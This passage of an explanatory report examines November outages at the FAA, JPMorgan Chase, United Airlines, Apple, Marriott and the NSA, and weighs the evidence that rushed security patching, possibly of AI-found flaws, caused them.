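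"Canceled" fits the other numbers better. FlightAware still showed 5,000 delays on Monday afternoon, when the worst was over, so delays and cancellations over the three days would probably total far more than 18,000. If airlines canceled 18,000 flights between Friday and Sunday, and the FAA's count for Friday is right, about 5,500 of the cancellations came over the weekend.

### Why the FAA was replacing copper wire

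The centers reach distant radar and radio sites through a private network called the FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure, or FTI. L3Harris, a defense and technology company, has run it since 2002. Much of its equipment is based on older designs, and Bedford has called FTI a "patchwork, archaic federal telephone network."

The older parts use time-division multiplexing, which telephone companies developed to share one cable among many calls. If 24 radio lines share a cable, each line gets its own brief time slot, thousands of times a second, and keeps that slot even when nobody is talking. Voices and radar data therefore arrive at a steady pace, but a slot can't grow when there is more data to send.

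Modern networks split data into packets, each labeled with an address, and send them whenever there is room. Routers use the addresses to forward the packets. Fiber-optic cable suits this method and carries far more data than copper. L3Harris describes the copper lines as "increasingly unsupportable," so the FAA can't keep the old system as it is.

A radio built for fixed time slots can't use a packet network directly, so the contractor adds a device at each converted site that translates between the two. *FAA leader to face Congress* (Funk, 2026) reports that L3Harris had installed these devices at least 68 times before without problems. Juniper Networks, which is owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), makes the devices. Most officials and reporters call the device a router, but HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, insists it is "a simple bridge" between old circuits and newer networks.

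Bedford told the House that the FAA had finished 3,700 conversions from copper to fiber and had 1,500 to go, which matches L3Harris's statement that it was more than 70 percent done. But the company's long record with fiber is weaker evidence about the Juniper device. L3Harris told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers, of which only 69 were operating. Even 68 successes in a row don't prove that a device is safe, because if one installation in 30 went wrong, there would still be about a one in ten chance of a run that long.

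### How one device flooded a national network

Bedford gave the fullest account of the failure in testimony on December 1, which *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes at length. On October 21, an L3Harris technician tried to install the device in El Dorado, could not get it to work and suspended the job. The technician was an Air Force veteran who officials said had done the same work on the FAA network many times.

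The technician returned on November 13 and ran into trouble again. According to Bedford, the fiber line had a fault that the technician did not know about, and it made the connection unstable. As a result, the device could not configure itself by choosing the settings it needed to exchange data with the rest of the network. The technician "ultimately forced it through," Bedford said. With the wrong configuration in place, messages began to flood the backup copper line and spread from there.

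The FAA measured roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A connection attempt is a short message that one device sends to open a link with another. If the link drops, the device sends another request, and on an unstable line this can go on indefinitely. Duffy described the problem as "a loop of data." In a loop, a message returns to a device that has already forwarded it, and the device forwards it again, so old messages keep circulating as new ones join them. Repeated requests and a loop could both have contributed.

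A modern router can easily handle 250 short messages a second, but *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) notes that the older equipment on the FAA's network was slower. It probably had to spend processing time on every message, which left less for passing along radar and voice data. That would explain why the signals faded in and out instead of disappearing.

The backup lines did not help. In El Dorado, the flood traveled over the backup line itself. The control centers' second lines could protect against a broken cable or failed equipment, but not against unwanted messages that arrived on both lines.

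L3Harris has not publicly explained why a fault at one radio site reached centers across the country, according to Hanson. Ideally, separate sections of the network would have limited the damage, as Microsoft's regional barriers should have the day before.

The Texas site is also hard to explain. A router that L3Harris had installed there a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned on November 13, and a bad installation on a broken fiber line in Arkansas does not by itself account for trouble hundreds of miles away. The flood may have disrupted the Texas router, or both devices may have shared a weakness that the events in El Dorado exposed. The FAA took the second possibility seriously enough to switch off the suspect function on more than 60 other Juniper devices and stop installing new ones.

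Bedford acknowledged at the same hearing a "design flaw" that neither the FAA nor L3Harris had noticed until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time." This is a latent defect, in the terms used for the Microsoft outage. Burke's quotations don't list the three elements, but they were probably the fault in the fiber, the forced configuration and the way the older equipment responded to the flood.

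### How the explanation changed

The FAA's first statement, about communication issues, contained almost no explanation. The accounts that followed gradually moved from old technology to the contractor's conduct.

| Date | Who | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| November 13 | Officials, on the first day | Old technology "got overloaded" |
| November 14 | Duffy | "Contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment" |
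| November 15 | FAA | A flood of connection attempts linked to El Dorado and Amarillo; root cause still under investigation |
| November 30 | L3Harris | An "incompatibility" between two types of router |
| December 1 | Bedford | A bad installation and configuration, on a fiber line with a fault |
| December 1 | HPE | Its device worked as configured and did not fail |
| December 2 | Duffy | A configuration problem and inadequate monitoring by L3Harris |

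The first explanation in the table comes from *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026). Some early reports also mentioned an update and a reboot, which may have been a loose description of the equipment work rather than a reference to patching. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that by the next day Duffy was saying L3Harris had been updating old technology at a remote location, and by "updating" he meant replacing equipment.

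Over the weekend, federal officials and L3Harris tested the Texas and Arkansas routers with help from Juniper, the FBI and the network company Cisco, according to *FAA ground stop* (Kite, 2026). By Monday the Arkansas router was in an L3Harris laboratory in Florida, according to *FAA* (Fanelli, 2026). L3Harris, whose work was under suspicion, therefore had custody of an important piece of evidence, although other companies and the FBI took part in the testing.

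King had already reported a misconfiguration that Monday, two weeks before Bedford testified. Bedford's testimony on December 1 added the failed attempt in October, the fault in the fiber and the decision to force the installation through.

### Which router L3Harris meant

L3Harris (2026) said on the evening before Bedford's hearing that an "incompatibility between two different types of network routers" had caused a "flooding" of messages, and that a recent switch from copper to fiber had made the problem worse. It said it had taken immediate steps to prevent a repeat and had asked "the router manufacturer" to change its software. The company did not name the manufacturer or either type of router.

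Funk thought the manufacturer was the company that makes the new routers, which would be HPE. HPE told Burke the next day that it did not make the router in question. The FAA has said it was replacing 20-year-old Cisco routers with Juniper equipment, so Cisco is the obvious alternative. Cisco has repeatedly refused to comment, and L3Harris would not tell Burke which company it meant.

The answer would help settle who was at fault. If the new device sent messages it should not have, HPE's software may need correcting. If the messages were normal and the old routers mishandled them, the weakness was in the Cisco equipment, and perhaps L3Harris should have found it before connecting the two.

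HPE's defense that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" shifts attention to the technician but doesn't show that the product was well designed. A device can follow its settings exactly and still flood a network. A safer design might limit how often the device retries a failed connection, whatever settings the installer chooses.

All four explanations could be true, and the companies mostly disagree about which one the investigators should treat as decisive. The fault in the fiber explains why the installation was failing, and forcing the installation through explains how the device came to run with the wrong settings. An incompatibility could explain why those settings produced a flood instead of one dead radio line. Poor monitoring would explain why L3Harris took so long to find the source.

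### The missing logs and the request for an inquiry

Bedford's account is still preliminary. The FAA has been unable to interview the technician, so Bedford's description of what the technician did not realize must come from someone else or from records of the work.

Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on December 2 that L3Harris had also refused to hand over its logs from November 13. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said. Network equipment automatically logs its messages, settings and errors, and these records could show when the technician changed the configuration, how quickly the flood spread and when somebody first noticed it.

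L3Harris disputed the accusation, saying it had provided network test logs, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The two sides may be referring to different records. Results from tests the company ran after the failure would not replace a minute-by-minute record of the failure.

Duffy said L3Harris had "wholly insufficient" equipment to watch the network and that the FAA would bring in another company to monitor L3Harris. He had argued in November that the stop could have been shorter if L3Harris had spotted the problem sooner. L3Harris has not publicly accepted that criticism, but it promised to invest in "enhanced monitoring, detection and resolution of technical issues."

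Shortly after the Senate hearing, the Department of Transportation asked its Inspector General, a watchdog inside the department who works independently of its leadership, to investigate L3Harris. Duffy's memo raised potential problems with testing and disclosure before the devices went into use, installation quality, network monitoring, and the response to the incident. *Duffy teases changes to tech leadership at Transportation Department* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department wants to know whether L3Harris broke its contract, misrepresented material facts or submitted false claims. The department also asked for an audit of the FAA's oversight.

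The point about testing challenges a central part of L3Harris's defense, its statement that the incompatibility escaped "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification." If the Inspector General finds that the testing was inadequate, or that L3Harris knew of a problem and did not disclose it, the failure will look much less like bad luck. L3Harris says it welcomes the investigation and will cooperate.

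The Inspector General traced a similar FAA outage, which delayed 820 flights in 2009, to a router that a technician from Harris had misconfigured. Harris later merged with L3 to form L3Harris. The FAA and its contractor therefore had reason to know that one badly configured router could disrupt air traffic, though the 2009 case does not show what happened in El Dorado.

### What each party stands to gain

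L3Harris has the most to lose. The FAA pays it roughly $1 billion a year to keep the network running, and Burke reports that its contract to upgrade the infrastructure is worth $1.7 billion and could grow to $3.5 billion. The company can defend itself much more easily if the cause was an incompatibility between other companies' products than if a technician forced through a failing installation. HPE wants to protect the reputation of equipment that the FAA planned to install widely.

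Duffy and Bedford also have a motive to blame L3Harris, because their own agencies were supposed to supervise its work. But both have accepted some responsibility. Bedford said in November, "I take full responsibility for it," and Duffy told senators that "there should have been far better oversight." These admissions go against the speakers' interests, so they deserve more weight than the accusations against L3Harris.

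Senator Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's top Democrat, told Duffy at the December 2 hearing that the FAA needed to supervise contractors "every step of the way" and called such supervision part of change management. She also objected to "one person doing three jobs" during such a complex overhaul. The FAA's acting chief information officer was also its acting chief AI officer and its acting assistant administrator for information and technology. The Department of Transportation also had an acting technology chief, and Duffy said the search for a permanent one was continuing.

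Duffy and Bedford also want more money for air traffic control. Congress approved $12.5 billion for an overhaul in 2025, and after the ground stop Duffy nearly doubled a request for further funding, to $50 billion. President Donald Trump said that if the failure had a "silver lining," it was that Congress now seemed receptive to paying.

Wilkinson reports that members of the House committee complained of missing details in the department's request, and that some called it "whiplash-inducing." The request ran to two pages and split the money into five areas of roughly $10 billion each. Bedford promised the members a much fuller briefing. The lawmakers could also ask why the FAA needed so much more when it had legally committed only about $4.5 billion of the first $12.5 billion. Bedford replied that about $3.5 billion of the $12.5 billion was for later stages. That leaves $9 billion available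 now, of which the FAA has committed half.

The ground stop only partly supports the request. Old equipment on the network could not handle the flood, and a network without it might have lost only one radio site. Bedford also said the FAA was late in building FTI's replacement and "desperately" needed money to catch up. But the failure happened during an upgrade that was already funded. More money would not have repaired the fiber line in El Dorado or stopped the technician, and a bigger construction program would give contractors more chances to make the same kind of mistake. The supervision Duckworth asked for would have addressed the failure more directly.

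### Whether the ground stop fits the patching account

A change triggered this failure. The flood began soon after the technician turned on the new device, and the network stabilized when L3Harris blocked the two sites. The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack, and the White House denied that a "nefarious act" caused the stop. The fiber fault and the weakness in the network's design may both have existed for some time, but they had not grounded flights nationwide before.

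The change was not a security patch, and no official account describes it as one. Bedford called the replacement of old routers "ordinary course-of-business stuff," and L3Harris referred to a "copper-to-fiber upgrade." Duffy's memo to the Inspector General concerned testing, installation and monitoring. If the work had been an urgent security fix, L3Harris would have had a strong incentive to say so, because that would be a better excuse than a botched routine replacement.

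Readers could mistake two details for evidence that a patch caused the ground stop. Bedford described the planned replacement for FTI as a "cyber secure digital architecture," so better security is one aim of the wider overhaul. But that system is not finished, and the device in El Dorado was part of the existing network. L3Harris also asked a manufacturer for new software, which is a patch in the broad sense, but it did so after the ground stop, to keep the flooding from happening again.

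The work was not meant to close a vulnerability, so there was no flaw for AI to have found. The nearest thing to an official link with AI came from Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who predicted more outages in late November. Betz (2026), in *US intel chief warns of 'bumps in the road' amid tech upgrades*, describes the warning as covering both banking and aviation, and attributes the predicted outages to aging infrastructure and "AI-driven upgrades." That phrase does not fit El Dorado, because the FAA and L3Harris had converted thousands of lines before November because, they said, copper had become too hard to support.

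The evidence on haste is mixed. L3Harris had 23 days between the two attempts in El Dorado, which was enough time to test the fiber line before trying again. The company had also installed about 330 upgraded routers that were not yet in operation, which does not suggest it was rushing to switch them on. On the day, though, somebody chose to finish a failing job instead of stopping, and nobody has publicly explained why. The technician may have been under pressure to finish, or may have misread the problem after many successful installations.

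The technician was also working at a bad time, a Friday afternoon, when air traffic is heavy. Far fewer flights would have been waiting to leave in the middle of the night, though the flood would still have happened.

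## The outage at JPMorgan Chase and the trouble reported at other banks

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, blamed its November 16 outage on a software bug in a one-sentence explanation. It did not name the faulty software or say what triggered the bug, whereas Microsoft published incident reports and the FAA's leaders testified in Congress. A faulty patch would fit Chase's explanation, but so would several events unrelated to patching. Chase was the only bank to confirm a failure of its own that day, although customers of at least four others complained.

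### What Chase customers could not do

Complaints about Chase on Downdetector passed 3,400 soon after 10 a.m. on Monday, according to Inquisitr's *Chase works to fix online banking issue as reports pass 3,400* (2026). The figure comes from the San Francisco Chronicle, so the time is probably Pacific, or soon after 1 p.m. Eastern. *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages* (Dina, 2026) reports a peak of nearly 5,000 complaints at around 2 p.m. Eastern, which fits that reading. If the Chronicle meant Eastern time, the trouble took at least four hours to reach its peak.

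Transactions were back to normal by Monday evening, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026). Chase gave no exact start or end, but these times suggest the outage lasted between five and eleven hours.

According to figures from The Hill that Dina cites, 52 percent of the complaints concerned balances and transactions, 21 percent logging in on the web, and 17 percent transfers. Earlier in the day, web login had been the most common complaint. Customers may have got back into their accounts but been unable to see their balances, or the two counts may cover different hours.

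Some customers also wrote on social media that they could not use their ATM cards or finish transactions in branches. *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026) also mentions trouble withdrawing money. These reports come from customers, but if they are accurate, the fault was not limited to the website, because a broken website does not stop a teller from completing a deposit. The website, the ATMs and the tellers all depend on shared systems that hold account balances and record transactions, and a fault there could affect all three.

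Chase told customers that they still had access to their accounts and funds. That was probably true for most of them, but less so for those whose ATMs would not dispense cash. No one reported missing money.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people had trouble. More than 70 million people use Chase's website or app, so 5,000 complaints would come from fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Most people whose banking app fails try again later and never report it.

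### What the bank said and left out

Chase posted on X that it had "a temporary issue related to a software bug in on-premise hardware systems." It added that it was taking longer than usual to serve some customers, that other banks might notice the problem in transactions with Chase, and that it hoped to fix everything by the end of the day.

"On-premise" means the machines were in the bank's own facilities, not in a data center rented from a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon. EconoTimes takes "a software bug in hardware" to mean a bug in a program running on the bank's own computers. The phrase could also mean a bug in firmware, the software built into equipment such as storage units and network switches. The manufacturer usually writes firmware and its patches, so in that case the mistake may have been a supplier's.

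The bank's denials of an attack varied in strength. On X, and in the statement quoted in KIRO 7's *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry* (2026), Chase said there was "no evidence" that the problem was cyber-related. Its spokesman Joe Evangelisti told Bussewitz and Sweet that "it is not cyber-related." Three days later, news broke that hackers had obtained some of Chase's customer marketing data. *Chase Bank customers may be affected after hackers access marketing data* (Boggs, 2026) reports that the bank said the theft was unrelated to the outage. That is believable, because thieves who want to copy data have good reason to avoid drawing attention to themselves by disrupting the service.

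Chase did not say whether it had installed or changed anything shortly before the failure, or whether engineers fixed the problem by undoing a change. It also does not appear to have answered The Washington Sun's report that bank executives privately blamed patches. The passages of that report on Slashdot only repeat Monday's explanation and attribute it to "banks such as JP Morgan Chase," but no other bank is known to have blamed a bug.

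### Which other banks failed

By early Monday afternoon, Downdetector users had reported that Bank of America, Chase, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo and Truist were failing or having problems, according to the Associated Press' *Customers at major US banks report difficulty with some online services* (2026). By evening, most of the companies that had responded said their own systems were working.

| Company | What it said, or what reporters found | Confirmed a failure of its own? |
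|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own systems | Yes |
| Bank of America | Systems operating normally | No |
| Citigroup | No problems with its banking services | No |
| U.S. Bank | Not directly affected, but some Zelle payments might be late | No |
| Wells Fargo | No immediate comment | No |
| Truist | No reported statement | No |
| Zelle | Network fully operational | No |

It is unclear whether Wells Fargo and Truist had outages, because a lack of confirmation does not prove that their systems worked. Forlini lists Wells Fargo among the banks that "suffered outages" but gives no source, and the same list is apparently wrong about Bank of America.

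Complaint trackers can make a working bank look broken. Downdetector lets anyone report a problem with any company, but it can't check whether that company caused the problem. Suppose a Wells Fargo customer uses Zelle to send $50 to a friend who banks at Chase. Wells Fargo takes the money from the sender's account and passes on the payment, but Chase's systems are slow to credit the friend. The sender sees "pending" in the Wells Fargo app and reports Wells Fargo.

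The same thing can happen when a customer transfers money between their own accounts at two banks. News coverage then adds to the number of reports. When people read that several major banks are down, they check their apps, and some report a forgotten password or a weak phone signal as part of the outage.

The pattern of complaints fits a spillover from Chase better than a failure at every bank on the list. There were fewer complaints about the other banks, and U.S. Bank warned specifically about Zelle payments involving another institution. The company that runs Zelle also said that a problem at "the financial institutions" might be delaying payments. A failure in Zelle itself would have delayed payments that didn't involve Chase, and would not have stopped Chase customers from seeing their balances.

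### Why a bank could plausibly break itself by patching

Many large banks still keep their central account records on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions reliably. Some of the programs on them are decades old. Banks have since connected these records to websites, phone apps, card networks, fraud checks and payment services such as Zelle. Each added connection makes it more likely that a patch will cut off an old program that nobody thought to test.

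Banks also have less freedom than most companies to put off a patch. The card industry's security standard, for example, gives companies one month to install patches for critical flaws. Examiners expect banks to fix serious weaknesses promptly, but also to test changes and keep payments moving. These demands conflict when the number of patches grows faster than the staff.

JPMorgan had early access to the AI tools that are adding to the load of security fixes. In April 2026 Anthropic named it as a partner in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early use of the Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities. The bank's technology leaders have also published *Fortifying the enterprise*, which lists ten "actions to take now" for other companies preparing for attacks in the AI era. JPMorgan therefore probably had AI-found flaws to fix in November, but the number of flaws and the systems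 affected are not public.

The failure happened on a Monday, which also suggests that a weekend change may have caused it. Banks prefer to make risky changes at weekends, when fewer customers are using their systems, and a fault that appears only under heavy load may stay hidden until Monday. Microsoft had released its monthly patches the previous Tuesday. It has fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys cited by Reuters.

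But weekends are also when banks install new features and replace equipment. Many companies stop making nonessential changes before Thanksgiving and the holiday shopping season, so mid-November can be busy with changes of every kind. Chase was also preparing to become the issuer of Apple's credit card, a large project unrelated to patching. Nobody has linked that project to the outage, but a big bank always has other work under way that could break something.

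### What regulators asked

Regulators asked lenders about containment and a possible attack, according to Reuters' sources. Those questions are not evidence that patching caused the outage, because a regulator would ask both after almost any failure at a bank this large. Other banks send it payments all day, and an attacker might try the same method on them.

Regulators may well know more than the public. A federal rule that took effect in 2022 requires a bank to notify its main regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer incident, whether an accident or an attack, has seriously disrupted its services. JPMorgan's main regulator is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury Department. Such notices are normally confidential, and if the bank filed one, it may have given a fuller account of the failure than it gave its customers.

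### Whether the Chase outage fits the patching account

"A software bug" and "a patch that went wrong" can describe the same event, as they do with Microsoft's July fix. If the bank's wording is accurate, it still rules out some causes and makes others unlikely.

| Possible cause | Would "a software bug" describe it? | Would it fit the patching account? |
|---|---|---|
| A new security patch contained a mistake | Yes | Yes, if AI had found the flaw and staff had rushed |
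| A restart after patching exposed a latent defect | Yes | Only partly, because any restart might have done the same |
| An ordinary update, such as a new feature, contained a mistake | Yes | No |
| An old bug surfaced under heavy load, with no recent change | Yes | No |
| Staff took too many servers out of service for patching | Not really | Yes, if the patches were for AI-found flaws |
| Equipment broke or lost power | No | No |
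| Attackers disrupted the bank | No | No |

The congressional official quoted in the Sun may have meant that patching left too few servers running. Chase's explanation is evidence against that version of the claim. It fits better with a bad patch that got through because staff had too many patches to test.

There is little public evidence on whether a change triggered the Chase outage. Stanciuc, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that most of the affected organizations blamed system upgrades that went wrong. Chase did not mention an upgrade, so it should not count as one of them.

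The best public support for the claim that patching caused the banks' problems comes from Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan. He said on November 24 that "real-time AI cybersecurity patching" was causing recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Unlike the Sun's sources, Moynihan spoke on the record, and his bank has thousands of people working on such fixes. "Real-time" may mean that banks were patching systems while customers were using them, which would fit a failure in the middle of a working day.

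Moynihan is still an indirect witness to what happened at Chase. Bank of America is a competitor with no obvious access to Chase's engineering records, and it said its own systems were working on November 16. Moynihan may also have been one of the executives who spoke to Congress, in which case his public statement and the private one are the same evidence. His phrase is as unclear about AI's role as "AI-driven patches" was in coverage of the Sun's story.

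Moynihan's remark and the statement from Senator Warner's office about "banking outages" make it more likely than not that some kind of security patching contributed to the trouble at Chase. The case that AI found the flaws and that the bank rushed the fixes is weaker. Nobody has identified a vulnerability that the bank was fixing, so nobody can say whether AI found it. There is also no public evidence that Chase's staff skipped a test or shortened a staged rollout.

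Chase could answer much of this without giving attackers useful information. It would only have to say when it last changed the faulty software and whether that change was a security patch.

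## The failures at United Airlines, Apple and Marriott

Unlike JPMorgan Chase, Apple disclosed that a change to its own systems caused its outage. It did not say what the change was for, so it could have been a rushed fix for an AI-found flaw or something unrelated to security. United Airlines and Marriott gave no cause. All three companies restored service the same day, and none is known to have published an incident report.

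### United Airlines

On the afternoon of Monday, November 16, United pilots began telling air traffic controllers that they could not get their aircraft's final weight. *'Widespread System Outage' Snarls United Flights* (Ewing, 2026) reports the same problem at several airports. A pilot in Houston asked the tower for permission to stay at the gate until the system worked again. News of the outage appeared soon after 5 p.m. Eastern, and *United resolves tech issue, expects some delays* (Mutzabaugh, 2026) reported before 7 p.m. that the airline had fixed it. The usual estimate of the outage's length, one hour and 40 minutes, counts from the pilots' first reports, so the fault may have started a little earlier.

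A plane can't safely take off without these numbers. Its weight determines how fast it must go to lift off, and so how much runway it needs. Balance matters because a plane with too much weight toward the tail may pitch up too sharply. The airline must first know how many people and bags are on board, so the crew gets the final figures shortly before departure. The pilots then use performance software, often on a tablet, to check that the plane can take off in that day's weather.

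Pilots used to work out the weights by hand and radio in the results, according to ABC News. Now computers do the calculation and load the results into the plane, so crews have little backup if the computers fail. Steve Arroyo, a safety expert and former United pilot, said the airline was right to delay flights.

According to the pilots' union, United lost crew messaging as well as the weights. A messaging failure alone could explain both losses, because airlines commonly calculate the weights on the ground and send them to the cockpit as a message. The fault did not affect United Express flights, which are run by separate regional airlines, so it was probably in a system that only United's own crews use.

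Some accounts exaggerate the outage. Tangermann wrote that United had to "delay and cancel countless flights," but linked to a copy of the Associated Press story, which reported about 600 delayed flights and did not mention cancellations. United may still have canceled some flights.

Even 600 probably overstates the number of delays the outage caused, because FlightAware counts late flights whatever the reason. Inquisitr's *United Airlines halts departing flights amid system outage* (2026) gives a count of 418 by late afternoon, so the total rose by roughly 180 by the evening. That increase is only a rough guide to the outage's effect, because some of the 418 flights were probably already late because of it and some of the later delays would have happened anyway. Airlines were also still recovering from the nationwide ground stop three days earlier. Raw Story's *Apple services suddenly crash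 in 'massive' outage* (2026) mentions the outage and more than 590 delays in the same sentence, so readers could easily assume that the outage caused them all.

United described the problem only as "a technology issue affecting departing flights" and said it had seen no indication of a cybersecurity problem. It did not say whether anyone had changed a system beforehand, so the first question in the four-link test, on which the other three depend, remains unanswered.

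The timing is weak evidence both for and against a patch as the cause. Late Monday afternoon is a bad time for planned work on a system that every departing flight needs, so a routine update seems unlikely, but an urgent security patch might not have waited until night. The quick recovery is consistent with engineers rolling back an update, but they could also have restarted a server or switched to a backup.

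United's November failure may have a more ordinary explanation. In August 2025 the airline delayed more than 1,000 flights when a system called Unimatic failed for several hours. Unimatic holds flight information and feeds it to other systems, including the ones that calculate weight and balance. That failure came eight months before Anthropic announced the Mythos model, so United can lose its weight figures without a flood of AI-found flaws. The Associated Press asked whether the same system had failed again in November, and United replied that it had nothing further to say.

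### Apple

Complaints about Apple began to rise shortly before noon Eastern on Tuesday, November 17, according to CBS News. Apple's status page listed full outages of the App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare, its repair and support plan, as well as trouble signing in to iCloud. Status Is Down's *Apple restores services after internal update disrupts App Store and iCloud access* (2026), an article on an outage-tracking site, adds that iCloud Mail and the web versions of iCloud's apps also performed poorly.

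The status page described the sign-in problem as affecting "all users," according to Technopolis News' *iCloud, App Store and Apple Music go down* (2026). People who had already signed in may have noticed nothing unless their phone asked for the password again, so "all users" does not mean that every iCloud customer was locked out. Others had bought a new iPhone and could not activate it.

The failure also affected Apple's stores. A customer in Philadelphia told the local station NBC10 that an employee had said the store could not process transactions, according to Raw Story. A Reddit user described a similar visit in New York: "Can't sell anything, can't do repairs." Another user, posting in a forum for Apple employees, wrote that the corporate offices were "all offline." The posts are anonymous, but the New York account is consistent with the one from Philadelphia.

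Apple did not list Apple Pay among the affected services, but it drew more than 2,000 complaints at the peak, compared with about 1,800 for iCloud, according to Free Press Journal's *Apple Rules Out Cyberattack, Reveals Internal Software Update Behind Widespread Outage*. Customers who could not buy something in the App Store may have blamed Apple Pay, or Apple's list may have been incomplete.

By 4:45 p.m. Apple had fixed iCloud sign-in and AppleCare but was still working on the tools that businesses and schools use to manage their devices. A spokesperson said everything was working as of about 5:46 p.m., nearly six hours after complaints began to rise. In *Apple Outage*, Kanchwala says the outage lasted nearly four hours, but that figure may cover only the most widely used services.

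#### What Apple updated

An Apple spokesperson gave a one-sentence explanation in an email quoted in CBS News' *Apple says some services remain disrupted after outages caused by internal update* (2026): "An internal update caused some outages this morning." The company also ruled out a cyberattack.

 

EconoTimes' *Apple Services Recover After Outage as U.S. Disruptions Hit Flights* (2026) reports that Apple did not identify or describe the update or say how many people were affected. According to Status Is Down, Apple also did not say which component failed, how engineers had tested the update or what they did to recover.

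"Internal" probably means that Apple changed its own servers or network, not the software on customers' phones. Nothing in Apple's statements suggests that phones received a faulty update, though a Futurism headline, "iPhones Suddenly Lose Functionality," could give that impression.

If the reports from stores and offices are accurate, the failures affected both employees and customers, so the update probably broke something both groups depend on, such as the system that checks passwords or the network that connects Apple's servers. A fault in the password system could lock a cashier out of the sales software and a customer out of iCloud at the same time.

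#### Whether Apple's outage fits the patching account

By Apple's own account, a change triggered the outage. Unlike Chase, Apple therefore fits the description in Stanciuc of organizations that blamed failed upgrades.

It is unknown whether the update was a security patch. Companies also update shared systems to add features, replace expiring certificates or handle more traffic. Apple's silence is weak evidence either way, because its general policy is not to discuss security problems until it has investigated them and released any necessary fixes, and it might have said equally little about a routine change.

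Like JPMorgan, Apple was a partner in Project Glasswing, so it may have had AI-found flaws to fix in November. But nobody has connected any such flaw to this update.

The evidence of haste is also thin. A staged rollout should have limited the damage to a small share of customers, so either Apple did not stage the update or the early stages did not reveal the fault. Skipping stages could be a sign of hurry, but some changes are hard to stage because a new setting in a shared login system or network can take effect everywhere at once. Engineers can make a mistake in such a setting even when they are not rushed.

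### Marriott

Little public information is available about the Marriott failure. Complaints began to rise at about 9:17 a.m. Eastern on November 17. By 5:01 p.m., when the Associated Press published an updated story, Marriott had told the agency that it had "resolved a technical issue" with signing in to its website and Bonvoy app. The problem therefore lasted less than eight hours, and possibly much less.

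Reddit users also described problems with reservations and check-ins, according to an earlier version of the story that ABC News carried. The sign-in fault could also explain these problems, because guests can use the app to book rooms and check in. Marriott's statement did not mention trouble at the front desks of its about 10,200 properties.

Marriott said a review had found no sign of a cybersecurity cause, but it did not say what the cause was. None of the four questions has an answer. A bad patch, an expired certificate or a failure at a supplier can each break a login page. Tangermann and Stanciuc, whose coverage spread the patching account, both leave Marriott off their lists of outages, so they do not clearly apply that account to Marriott.

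### What would have made news in another week

Marriott's problem probably would not have made national news on its own. It produced hundreds of complaints, and the Associated Press covered it in a few sentences of a story about Apple. By then reporters were looking for outages and covering even small ones. Raw Story also lists a failure of Amtrak's online booking system on the evening of the ground stop. Stranded air travelers were looking for other ways home, and they may have overloaded the website.

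United's outage would have been news in any week because it stopped a major airline from sending out its planes. But it was shorter and delayed fewer flights than the Unimatic failure of August 2025, and Arroyo had seen trouble with the weight and balance system before. Its timing was unusual, because airlines were still recovering from the ground stop.

Apple's outage was the most unusual of the three. Individual Apple services fail fairly often, but a failure that also keeps stores from selling anything is rare. A similar outage occurred on March 21, 2022, when Apple lost the App Store, Apple Music and iCloud along with systems its stores and offices used. Bloomberg reported at the time that Apple had told employees the cause was a problem with the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use.

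Apple's customer services, stores and offices also failed together in 2022, long before AI models were finding flaws by the thousand, so the breadth of the November failure is not a sign of rushed patching. The case for linking the two depends on what the update was for.

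## The failure of the NSA's classified network

The National Security Agency's internal network failed on the same day as Apple's services, also during a change. In this case, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, identified the change as patches for the web programming language PHP and blamed them for the failure. NSA officials reportedly also blamed patching in private. They could know first-hand what had happened to their own network, so the private account deserves more weight for this outage than for any other. But the network is classified, and the agency's public explanation is only three sentences long.

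### Three days of disruption

NSA employees use the network, NSANet, to store and share classified information, according to CBS News' *NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say* (2026). CNN's sources told Bertrand and colleagues that it was down, but one person told Matishak that it still worked on and off (*NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, 2026).

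Nobody has published the time the trouble began. The news was out by 11:25 a.m. Eastern on Tuesday, November 17, and the agency was already staggering arrivals at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The network therefore probably failed overnight or early in the morning, when technicians often do maintenance.

The agency staggered arrivals because tens of thousands of people normally sign in at about the same time each morning. If 30,000 people sign in within an hour, the network has to check 500 a minute, but spreading them over five hours cuts that to 100 a minute, which a weakened system might manage.

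Matishak reports that the NSA had closed the campus to most employees by Tuesday evening. The agency told nonessential staff in a "Code Gray" notice to come in at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, and later moved that to the afternoon. The cafeteria and the campus Starbucks stayed shut.

One of Matishak's sources said that the network was working by Wednesday, November 18, but that managers kept limiting arrivals because signing in strains it more than anything else employees do. Some outlets reported that the network had returned that day, probably because it was working again, but the disruption lasted three days. On Friday morning, Matishak reports, employees heard a recorded message that the agency was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions," and some buildings still opened late. The disruption had also interrupted work at NSA Georgia, a large site that focuses on the Middle East.

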